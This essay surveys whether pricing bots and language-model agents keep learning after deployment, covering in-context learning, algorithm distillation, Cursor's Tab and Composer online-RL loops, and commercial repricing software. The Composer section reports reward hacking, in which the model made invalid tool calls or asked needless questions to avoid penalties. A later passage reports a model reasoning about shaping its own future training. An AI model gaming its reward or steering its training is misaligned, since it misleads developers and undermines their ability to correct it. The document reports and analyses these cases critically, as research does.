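Whether an owner keeps a bot can also depend on what they compare its profit with. In another version of their attack, Rocher and colleagues kept the bot's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level while the attacker earned much more. In the logit market, the bot earned 0.242 and the attacker 0.360. An owner who looked only at the bot's past profit might keep it, but would have reason to withdraw it after seeing what the attacker earned.

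Copying a successful policy may also fail. The tables that earned collusive profits with their training partners lost most of those profits against opponents they had not trained with. An owner who moved such a table to another market would leave behind the partner its profits depended on.

### Tit-for-tat and other responsive policies

A policy can look adaptive without having a learning rule. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. A pricing version might open at 1.92 and then match whatever the rival charged in the previous round. If the rival cut its price and later raised it, the seller would follow both times, much as if it had learned from the cut. But the seller's response to a given price is the same in round 10,000 as in round 2, and it does not depend on profit. Rocher and colleagues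 point out that an attacker could easily lead such a seller to a high price and keep it there.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two policies of this kind by hand, using the same sort of table as their trained bots, and neither table changed during play. The first charged the competitive price if the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a higher price otherwise. When a scripted rival undercut it for five rounds, it punished the rival for exactly five rounds and then returned to the higher price. The second never returned to the higher price after being undercut. It charged the competitive price whenever its own last price was at that level, so its last price served as a record that a rival had once undercut it.

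Selection can also make fixed rules like these more or less common. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments that began with two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two language models. By the fifth phase of one run, four of the programmed strategies had died out. Tit-for-tat and both language models still had two copies each, and there were now six copies of win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

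The first reply to the fixed-policy view is that a policy conditioned on a long history may be a learning rule. Psychologists use even win-stay, lose-shift as a simple model of learning, because the result of one choice changes the next. The fixed policies that Collina and colleagues allow include every possible mapping from past play to prices, so they include the no-regret strategies that represent a person adjusting prices in response to results. The reply is weak for tit-for-tat, which depends only on the previous move, but a language model that reads months of sales could respond to them much as that person would.

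## The view that a frozen model still learns from its context

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithm as a policy that depends on a history long enough to cover the updates through which an agent improves. By that definition, a model that reads its own sales record can be a learning algorithm even though its weights don't change.

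### From a sales log to a price

*In-context adaptation* is a change in a frozen model's behaviour caused by a change in its context. Researchers usually call it *in-context learning* when the added text contains examples or results and the model does better at a task because of them. For the language-model seller, one decision goes as follows:

1. The software joins the instructions and the sales log into one text, splits it into tokens (words, parts of words and digits) and turns each token into a list of numbers.
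2. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. The numbers at the end of the text, where the next price will go, thereby take in information from earlier lines about prices and profits.
3. A small fixed network in the same layer transforms each list of numbers, and the next layer repeats both steps.
4. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws the price from these probabilities.
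5. Shoppers respond. The software adds the price and the profit to the log, and the next decision starts from the longer text.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the intermediate numbers, or hidden states, change as the model processes the prompt. The log carries the experience forward. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) stress in *Agentic In-Context Learning* that an agent in this loop also helps determine its own evidence. For example, if a seller never charges 1.80, its log will have no entry showing what that price earns.

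### Implicit gradient descent

Researchers disagree about what the fixed layers compute from the examples. One account is that they reproduce the arithmetic of gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, without changing a weight. Suppose the task is to predict $y$ from $x$, and the starting guess is $y = \omega_0 x$. One step of gradient descent on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with step size $\eta$, would change the prediction for a new $x$ to

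$$\omega_0 x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - \omega_0 x_i)\, x_i\, x$$

The sum weights the error on each example by the product of the old $x_i$ and the new $x$. A simple form of attention computes sums of exactly this kind. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting guess of zero and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for $x$ = 3 after one step is 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, which is halfway to the right answer of 6.

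*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) showed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out gradient descent for linear regression. It is less clear whether trained transformers do so. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) cites a comparison in which the layers of a trained 12-layer transformer resembled Newton's method, another way to solve the regression, more closely than gradient descent.

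*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the more general result that a context's effect on a transformer's output is identical to the effect of a particular small change in its weights. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2. The input is 3 without the sales log and 4 with it, so the log raises the output from 6 to 8. Removing the log and changing the multiplier to about 2.67 would also give 8.

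This identity is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. If the log moved the input for a different question from 5 to 5.5, the equivalent multiplier would be 2.2, so no single change in the weights reproduces the log's effect exactly for every question. The identity also holds for an untrained network, which has learned nothing useful. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can write any series of additive weight changes as a form of gradient descent. Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, adding examples to the context reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning on them, and the equivalent weight changes pointed in similar directions to those from fine-tuning.

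Evidence from ordinary language models is closer to the seller's case. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) had models produce eight outputs for a prompt, put the outputs and their scores into the context, and measured how much this changed the probability of each output. On reading-comprehension and mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between score and change in probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 across five open-weight models. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the same outputs, the correlation fell to nearly zero. The effect matches a standard reinforcement-learning update exactly only in their simplified model, but the shuffling test doesn't depend on that match. The test shows that the models responded to the scores themselves, much as a seller would have to respond to the profit column in its log.

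### Implicit Bayesian inference

Another account, which Kaneko and Baldwin trace to Xie and colleagues, is that a model uses its context to work out which of many familiar situations it is in. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive a version of this for a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm across many tasks. If training succeeds perfectly, the probability that the network takes action $a$ after history $x$ is

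$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, M)$$

Here $M$ is a possible task, $P(M \mid x)$ is the probability of that task given the history $x$, and $P(a \mid x, M)$ is the probability that the original algorithm would take action $a$ at this point in that task. Suppose the training tasks included only two kinds of market, in equal numbers. Given $x$, the original algorithm would charge 1.60 in the first kind and 1.80 in the second. If the history is three times as likely to come from the first kind as from the second, the network charges 1.60 with probability 75% and 1.80 with probability 25%. Each new line in the history shifts these probabilities.

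The two accounts suggest different limits on what a seller can learn. A model that only recognises familiar markets may fail in a new kind of market, whereas one that fits a rule to the data might still cope. Laskin and colleagues tested something close to this with a game of ten options. The odd-numbered options were usually better in 95% of the training tasks, while the even-numbered options were usually better in testing. Their frozen network still adapted. But even-numbered options had been better in some training tasks, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would do in a market unlike any in its training data.

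Neither account has to be right for the view to bear on what competition can select. Profit depends on how a seller's prices respond to its history, so two sellers that respond identically will earn the same whatever happens inside their models.

### Algorithm distillation

The clearest demonstration that fixed weights can hold a learning rule comes from networks trained for the purpose. In *algorithm distillation*, Laskin and colleagues ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the full history of each run. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history up to that point. Because each history ran from early mistakes to later successes, the transformer could predict the actions well only by modeling how the original learner improved.

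The researchers then froze the transformer, gave it a new task and let its context fill with its own actions and rewards. The transformer improved by trial and error and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. A comparison network trained only on expert play did poorly on the ten-option game. Both networks had fixed weights and could read a history, but only the first had training data that showed an algorithm learning.

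Wu and colleagues show that the method extends to the rules that pricing bots use. They trained transformers to imitate UCB, Q-learning and a planner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. The frozen copies closely matched all three, although the Q-learning copy deteriorated most when the task ran longer than in training. A frozen network can therefore do approximately what a table-based bot does, using the history instead of a table.

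Commercial language models did not get their abilities this way, so the method is best read as proof of what fixed weights can contain. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), it can require thousands of separate training runs, and the ability to adapt from context can fade as training continues.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues bears more directly on learning dispositions. Their agent had to identify a hidden target and could pay to consult various tools before answering. Networks rewarded only for the final result came to behave most like the ideal planner, which considers what later queries could add, while networks rewarded at each step for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that judges each query as if it were the last. The two groups kept track of the evidence about equally well but differed in how they chose to gather it. The same difference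 appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on the task in ordinary language. Developers can therefore influence how a frozen model explores through the reward they use in training.

### The equivalence argument

The general argument needs no experiments. Any online learner, like the pricing bot, is a fixed function of its own record, because its state comes from applying the update function $\omega$ to each past experience in turn:

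$$\pi_t = \phi(\omega(\dots\omega(\omega(Z_0, S_0), S_1)\dots, S_{t-1})) = F(S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Conversely, any function $F$ from histories to choices can be written in terms of a state, an update and a decoding step. The state is the history itself, the update adds one line to it, and decoding applies $F$. A frozen model that reads its full history fits this description.

Consider a frozen seller whose prompt lists the last 20 periods, and which charges whichever of three prices has the highest average profit.

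| Price | Times charged | Total profit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 1.60 | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| 1.70 | 7 | 28 | 4 |

The seller charges 1.60, as would an online learner that stores running averages over the same 20 periods. Suppose demand then changes so that 1.60 earns nothing from here on, and the oldest lines to drop out of the log are all from periods at 1.50. After two bad periods the average for 1.60 is 40/10 = 4, the same as the average for 1.70. After three it is 40/11, or about 3.6, and both sellers switch to 1.70. No test of their prices could tell them apart. They also store similar data, because the online learner has to keep the 20 results to know what to subtract when one expires.

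The frozen seller also has something like a learning rate, which depends on the length of its log. If the log covered 100 periods, with the same averages and mix of prices, the seller would switch after 11 bad periods instead of 3. Its owner can change how fast it learns by editing one number in the software that builds the prompt.

Wu and colleagues prove that a transformer can serve as $F$ for a wide range of learners. For a fixed number of rounds, some frozen transformer approximates the learner's choice probabilities after every possible history to any desired accuracy, provided that these probabilities change smoothly with the learner's state. (A seller that picks the option with the highest average qualifies only if it sometimes picks a close second instead.) But results about what a network could do are easy to obtain. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*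 (2026) proves that even an attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions, given a suitable prompt made of numbers instead of words. Such proofs don't show whether the model behind a real seller has a good learning rule.

A sceptic can also object that the equivalence makes too many things count as learning. Tit-for-tat is a function from histories to choices, so it would count as a learner whose state is the rival's last move. Defenders therefore need a stricter test than dependence on the past. Run and Ding's survey of the field, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), requires that the context carry evidence that lets the model improve its later decisions. Tit-for-tat fails this test because it ignores profit. The seller with the 20-line log passes, since swapping the profits of 1.50 and 1.60 in its log would change its price.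 Kaneko and Baldwin applied the same check in their experiment by shuffling the scores.

### Where the equivalence fails

The frozen seller matches the online learner only while both have the same information. An online learner that keeps totals from its first day draws on more than the 20 periods in the frozen seller's log, which can put the frozen seller at a disadvantage. If the frozen seller charges 1.70 for 20 periods in a row, its log no longer contains anything about the other two prices, so it must either try them again or ignore them.

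Ma and colleagues measured this effect by training transformers to imitate UCB on a choice among several options, then interrupting the task halfway through with 50 or more meaningless steps. A transformer with a short window lost its earlier experience and had to explore again. One with a window longer than the training histories coped with 50 such steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. Long windows also require a lot of computation, because the work a transformer does grows with the square of the length of the text, and *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes that learning histories can run to millions of steps. Run and Ding point out that more history can also hurt, because old evidence can mislead after the environment changes, as the 100-period log did when demand for 1.60 disappeared.

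Resets between sessions are a more severe version of the same problem. A seller that sets a price every 15 minutes and starts each day with an empty log never has more than 96 results to work from, and it repeats its first-day mistakes every morning. The bot with a table carries what it has learned into the next day.

Summaries can also lose information in a less obvious way. "1.60 has worked best, earning about 5" fairly describes the table above but omits the number of trials. If the seller then made no profit at that price for three periods, its average would fall to 3.6 after 8 earlier trials but only to 4.8 after 80, and a seller with only this sentence could not tell which. The note "1.60: 8 trials, total 40" is just as short and includes the information the rule requires, at least if the seller averages over its whole past. Ma and colleagues' system suggests that compression can work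 well. It repeatedly condenses old history into a fixed number of learned memory tokens, and it matched UCB even after 200 meaningless steps. However, the researchers trained its compressor for that purpose, whereas a language model that summarises its sales in words may leave out details that its later decisions will require.

Defenders can accept all of this and still hold that a frozen model learns from its context. A seller with a nightly reset behaves like an online learner whose owner wipes its table every night, and a seller with a short window behaves like one that forgets quickly. Both learn poorly in some markets, but each still has a learning rule.

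Sensitivity to wording is harder to reconcile with this view, because a profit of 300 has the same effect on a table however it is described. If a language model reacted differently to "profit fell to 300" and "profit: 300", its learning rule would depend on phrasing. The best direct test is somewhat reassuring. When Wu and colleagues reworded the task descriptions for their fine-tuned Qwen models, results became modestly worse, but each model stayed closest to the same decision rule as before. When they attached the descriptions to the wrong tools, performance collapsed, as expected if the models were using the meaning. But these models had trained on the task and could choose only from a fixed list of actions, so a general-purpose model with a prompt written by a shopkeeper may be less stable. The order of the lines can also matter. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* reports that language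 models tend to give recent rounds more weight, whereas a plain average weights all rounds equally.

### Notes, playbooks and a change of model

Memory files preserve a seller's notes through these resets, so how much it can keep learning depends on what it writes down. If it rewrites the whole file every night, it could lose the trial counts each time.

Editing a playbook incrementally reduces that risk. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, on the research-summary site arxiviq, describes a method called Agentic Context Engineering, in which the model's weights stay frozen and the system places a growing document of guidance at the start of the prompt, updating it piece by piece. A pricing playbook might have separate entries for weekends, each rival and each product. After a bad weekend, the system would change only the weekend entry, much as Q-learning changes one cell of its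 table at a time.

A frozen model that learns through text can still forget what it learned. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in a study summarised by arxiviq, compared eight methods of adapting a language model to a sequence of changes. Some methods altered the model's weights, and others altered only text. One method that rewrites prompts adapted quickly to each new subject, but its performance on financial questions fell by nearly 40% as soon as it moved on to biology. The researchers treat new weights, a revised prompt and an edited memory as different forms of one changing state, as would defenders of this view.

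Notes in ordinary language, such as a file of prices and profits, have one clear advantage over other kinds of memory. If the model is replaced, its successor can still read them. The memory tokens in Ma and colleagues' system are lists of numbers that only the network trained alongside them can use.

The response to the file may not survive a change of model. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, GPT5-mini kept prices high after reading certain histories, while GPT5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever opponent it faced. Using a similar prompt, the same study could not reproduce earlier findings of collusion, and the provider had by then withdrawn the models used in the earlier work. This evidence is thin, since the prompts were not identical and the two GPT5 models differ in size, but it fits the view's prediction that replacing the model keeps the seller's records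 and changes the rule that turns them into prices.

### What makes up the rule

Run and Ding's notation shows which parts of a deployed agent belong to its learning rule:

$$C_t = \text{pack}_B(\text{history, notes, instructions}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, C_t)$$

The function $\text{pack}_B$ selects, retrieves or compresses material to fit a budget $B$, and the frozen model $\pi_\theta$ chooses an action from the resulting context $C_t$ and its current observation $o_t$. On this view, the weights and the deployment setup together fix the learning rule, and the context contains its results. Two sellers that use the same model but keep logs of 20 and 100 periods therefore have different learning rules. Two sellers with the same model and setup but different sales records share a learning rule and differ only in what they have learned.

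Competition could select among such learning rules. Owners can vary the length of the log, what the seller writes down, the advice in its instructions and the model it runs on. Any of these may affect profit. As with the bot's learning rate and table, an owner can copy a successful setup alone or copy the log and notes too. But the owner controls only part of the rule, because the weights belong to the developer. When the developer retires a model, part of the learning rule changes at once for every seller built on it, including those whose setups had been succeeding.

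## The view that the learner is the developer's update procedure

A new model version can reflect experience that no single seller's log contains. Suppose 1,000 shops run selling agents on the same frozen model, and most of them lose money by matching a rival's weekend discounts. The notes each agent keeps can help only its own shop. A developer that collects all the logs and trains the next version on them can change how the agents respond in every shop at once, including new shops that have no notes. On this view, the learner is the model together with the developer that replaces it, and a released version is one stage of the learning.

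The view is most convincing where versions are short-lived. If a developer replaces a set of weights after a few hours, no customer can keep it for long, but the method of producing the next set lasts. That method meets the standard that Run and Ding set for learning from context, since it uses evidence to improve later decisions. If users had rejected the actions they accepted, the next version would have behaved differently.

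### From logs to new weights

For a selling agent, one turn of the loop might go as follows:

1. The current version sets prices, and the developer's software logs what the model read, what it charged and what happened next.
2. The developer turns each record into a reward or a label. The reward might be the next day's profit, or a person might mark each price as sensible or not.
3. A training program changes the weights so that well-rewarded prices become more likely in similar situations.
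4. The developer tests the candidate, for example in simulated markets, and compares it with the current version.
5. If the candidate passes, the developer releases it, and its logs feed the next turn.

### Cursor's code-completion model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described two loops of this kind that run in hours. One trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab runs on every user action and handles over 400 million requests a day. They write that most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new named model every few months.

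Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In the team's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Another developer might set the rewards at 0.5 and −0.5, which moves the threshold to 50%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average under Cursor's example and −0.10 under the alternative. Two developers with identical logs would then train their models in opposite directions. Cursor's real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

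The training method, called policy gradient, estimates which change in the weights $\theta$ would raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model does $a$ in state $s$. The update makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. The average must be taken over actions of the current model. Once an update changes the weights, the existing data come from an old policy, so Cursor releases the new version and collects fresh data from its users. Releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Release is therefore a step in the training algorithm, and training and use are not clearly separate.

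The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and both models had handled the same requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement would then be almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, in which it edits files and runs commands. Developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the model. Their training loop therefore uses interactions with real users. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses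 into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The team then runs the updated model through a set of tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

Split tests of Composer 1.5 gave different versions to different users. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the team does not say how many cycles they took. Still, a comparison on live users is better evidence of improvement than a rising training score, because the score can rise without the model doing better work.

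Composer did this in two cases. In one, Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Training therefore taught Composer to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

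In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want the work done. That is true only to the extent that the reward reflects what users want. In both cases it did not, and engineers had to find and fix the fault.

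### Choices that distinguish developers

Developers can differ at every step of the loop.

| Choice | In Cursor's loops | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Live use of the current version | Fixed datasets or paid labelling |
| Reward | Accepted suggestions, signs of user satisfaction | Profit, or ratings by experts |
| What the update changes | All of Composer's weights | A small set of added weights, or a filter around the model |
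| Approval | Automatic tests for regressions | A split test before each release, or a customer's consent |
| Schedule | Hours | Weeks or months |
| Who shares a version | Users in general | One version for each organisation |

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 analysis of such a filter in GitHub's Copilot, a rival coding assistant. The analysis found that a small separate model used 11 inputs to score each possible suggestion, and that Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Law can also limit which data a developer uses, as it has for software that recommends rents.

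Several of these choices work like a pricing bot's settings. The reward determines whose payoff the product is trained to increase, the size and frequency of updates determine how fast it adapts, and the randomness in its actions determines how much it explores. But the update procedure is a less stable rule than $\omega$ in a bot, because Cursor's engineers rewrote their reward after seeing what it had produced, while a Q-learning bot never changes its own learning rate. A defender of the view therefore has to count the engineers' judgement as part of the learner, which makes the learner close to a firm.

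### Whether a model replaced every few hours is learning in deployment

A programmer who uses Composer for an hour probably works with one set of weights. If the programmer corrects the same mistake three times, the corrections enter the context but the weights do not change. Over a week, a five-hour update cycle could produce 33 versions, and the mistake may become rarer. The product that programmers know as Composer has then learned, although each checkpoint (one saved set of weights) learned nothing while in use.

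The delay alone does not show whether a system is learning online or being retrained. A table-based bot that sets a price every 15 minutes could save its results and update its table after every 20 prices, which also takes five hours. It would react more slowly, but it would still be learning online by the definition used so far, which allows small batches. Assuming an even rate, Cursor's Tab handles at least 25 million requests in an hour and a half, so its update loop looks like online learning when batches are measured in hours and like retraining when they are measured in actions.

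Composer still differs from the bot in two ways on any timescale. The bot's own sales change its table, while a single programmer's rejections barely affect the next version of Composer. The bot's program also writes every result straight into the table, whereas Cursor can refuse a candidate version. Composer therefore learns in deployment when considered as a service to all its users, but not when considered as one user's assistant.

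The useful unit for analyzing competition is whatever customers compare. A company that tried Composer for two weeks on this schedule could use 67 versions, so its opinion of Composer would depend more on Cursor's update procedure than on any one version. If the weights stayed the same for six months, the same trial would test a single model.

### Weight updates in late 2026

The largest general-purpose models still do not change their weights while in use. Anthropic, for example, commits to keeping the weights behind each model ID fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) judged in January that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models. Smaller changes are more common. Gradient Flow's survey of the field, *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, counts more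 than 20 startups whose business depends on systems that improve through use. Much of this improvement comes from revised memories and instructions, often with a person approving each change. The software company Salesforce describes a "frozen-weight self-improvement loop", which tests changes to the system around the model.

Some products do update model weights from live use. Besides Cursor, the clearest case is Trajectory, a startup that sells other companies the tools to do this. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey and the customer-service company Decagon. Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* reports the company's claim that some deployments are in production. The trade publication MediaPost reports that training currently happens weekly and that the goal is to update hourly or after every interaction. Customers choose which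 data enter training, and each update must pass their tests and approval steps, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*.

According to Baseten, the infrastructure company that serves Trajectory's models, its software releases a new version by splitting live traffic between it and the old one, and promotes the new version only if it performs better. This is already selection between policies within the update procedure, and a policy that loses the split test never reaches the wider market.

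Nearly all of this evidence comes from vendors describing their own products, and the companies and products change quickly. Cursor's figures predate its sale to SpaceX, which Cursor (2026) announced in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor's product had become Grok Build by December. Large named releases also continued alongside the fast loop. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that version's gains to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods.

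Research systems go further towards online learning. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from June that trains an agent while it works. One processor runs the agent and stores each conversation with its reward. Another repeatedly draws from this store to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen base model, and loads the result into the running system. The published algorithm has no test or approval step between training and use.

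Since a live agent can't replay the same moment to try another action, the system reuses each conversation for several updates. An older policy produced the earlier conversations, so the training step reweights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. If the old policy gave a response a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The method limits how much these ratios can affect an update. With one of the training algorithms, results improved as the permitted age of the data rose to 25 updates, then became unstable at 50.

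The researchers tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small language model that had to obey several complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. They used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and repeated each experiment nine times.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups (percentage points) | Final success, all groups |
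|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Self-distillation, which uses text feedback as well as a score, did far better than the rest. The experiment is good evidence that a deployed agent can learn by updating its weights from a short stream of experience. It is weaker evidence that updating weights works better than learning in context, because the context method did slightly worse than no adaptation at all, and a larger model with well-kept notes might have used the examples better. A program also checked each response against the task's rules. A seller's profit is a much noisier signal because it also depends on demand and rivals.

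Trajectory has extended the same self-distillation method to older data, so research and products overlap. But long tasks are still difficult. Trajectory's chief executive, Ronak Malde, reports in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) that training can diverge when an agent makes many tool calls in a row.

### Why most weights stay frozen

Updating weights can save money. A company that puts its documents into the context at the start of every session pays to process them each time, as Gradient Flow notes, while using knowledge stored in weights costs nothing extra. Even so, most developers keep weights fixed between releases.

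One reason is that a model stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so training on new material can overwrite what it could do before. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that this forgetting gets worse as language models grow. Developers can reduce it by mixing old data with the new or by training only an adapter, but Transformer reports that adapters suit small updates and cannot handle large changes in skill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that the same weights also store a model's learned refusals of harmful requests, so a model that forgets skills could lose those refusals too.

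Users could also push the weights in directions the developer doesn't want. If a model updated on every piece of feedback, Transformer argues, malicious users could easily make it racist. The Oxford analysis describes how a similar problem can arise without malicious users. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, and the developer rewards the model for satisfying users. Giving in to objections then earns a high reward on average, and the next version will give in more often, including to the other five. For a selling agent, the equivalent might be buyers who learn that complaints bring discounts.

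The third reason is that safety test results apply only to the weights that were tested. A government institute's tests of a frozen model cover what users will get until the next release, but if the weights keep changing, its report will describe a model that nobody uses any more. Cursor tests every version, which partly addresses this problem, but only automatic tests fit into a five-hour cycle. Experts checking whether a model would help someone make biological weapons would need far longer.

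Small losses can also accumulate between versions. If a developer compares each candidate only with its predecessor and ignores any drop below 0.1 percentage points, 33 releases in a week could lower the score on a refusal test by more than three points without any release failing the comparison. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it once it passes that limit. It also proposes logging what the model learned and separating its stable parts from its changeable ones, but acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

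Mistakes in weights are harder to undo than mistakes in text. An owner can delete a harmful note from a memory file, but researchers have no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. A developer can restore an earlier version, but that also discards everything useful that later versions learned.

### What one version passes to the next

In a loop like Composer's, each version starts from the previous version's weights, so it keeps most of that version's behaviour. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that this continuity extends much further, and that the targets developers now set for their models' behaviour will have a large influence on far more powerful models later. Those targets would include OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which OpenAI writes for the next three months at most.

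A model's actions can also influence what its successors inherit, because those actions become training data. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a misaligned action taken now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and considered this when deciding how to act. This suggests that a policy can take its own updating into account, which in another model might protect goals that the developer wants to remove.

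A rival company that obtains a model's weights gets a policy, which it can train further by any method. To copy the update procedure, it would also need the reward, the tests, a supply of users whose responses it can record, and probably some of the engineers who know when the reward has gone wrong. On this view, the learning rules that competition could favour belong to developers. These rules would spread mainly when a developer wins more customers or others imitate its methods.

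## Which commercial pricing software keeps learning after installation

The four views differ first on whether the pricing software that firms use changes its own parameters after installation. Vendors often keep the details of their algorithms secret, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### What vendors claim

In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) catalogued the repricing software that online sellers could buy in October 2021. They searched the web for terms such as "dynamic pricing", added products from software-comparison and market-research firms, and dropped any tool that only tracked rivals' prices or suggested price changes. This left 185 products from 130 firms, mostly in Europe and North America. For each product, they recorded the features the vendor advertised on its website or showed in a trial account.

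They mainly distinguish fixed-rule products from self-learning ones. A user of the repricer Prisync, for example, can set it to stay 5 euros above the cheapest competitor, subject to a minimum margin. If that competitor cuts its price from 40 euros to 34, the user's price drops from 45 to 39, but the rule stays the same. A self-learning product adjusts its behaviour based on past results and may experiment, so it can charge different prices under the same conditions at different times.

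| What the vendor claims | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-learning | 50 | 27% |
| AI, but not self-learning | 56 | 30% |
| Neither | 79 | 43% |

The middle row follows from the study's total of 106 products marketed as AI, self-learning or both. More than half of them are not marketed as self-learning, so the "AI" label is a poor guide to whether a product keeps learning.

The figure of 27% is also uncertain, because Calzolari and Hanspach could not inspect the software. They expect vendors to advertise a feature more readily than its absence, and they doubt that marketers use "self-learning" in its technical sense. Most vendors that claimed AI gave no details of how they trained it. Those that did usually described training on the seller's past sales or running A/B tests, which compare customers' responses to different prices. A vendor could use "self-learning" for a model that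 it trained once on a shop's sales history and then froze, or for one that it retrains every month. Calzolari and Hanspach add that vendors often train such algorithms at least partly offline, in simulated markets. The true share of products that updated themselves in live use was therefore probably below 27%, although some vendors may not have advertised the feature.

A count of products also doesn't measure how many sellers use each kind. Calzolari and Hanspach had no sales figures for the vendors, and their sample excludes software that companies build for themselves. A large retailer with its own data scientists may be more likely to use software that keeps learning than a small shop that subscribes to a vendor's product. But Amazon gives its sellers a free repricer that follows simple fixed rules, and that tool could have more users than many self-learning products combined.

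Fees give a rough idea of who could afford the more advanced products. For a hypothetical shop with 15,000 items and monthly sales of 5 million euros, products that claimed AI or self-learning cost an average of 1,968 euros a month, compared with 339 euros for the others. The medians were closer, at 618 and 195 euros, because a few very expensive products raised the first average. Half of the products had no public fee. A high fee was also only weak evidence of learning, since 32% of the 34 most expensive products with known fees claimed to be self-learning, barely more than in the whole sample.

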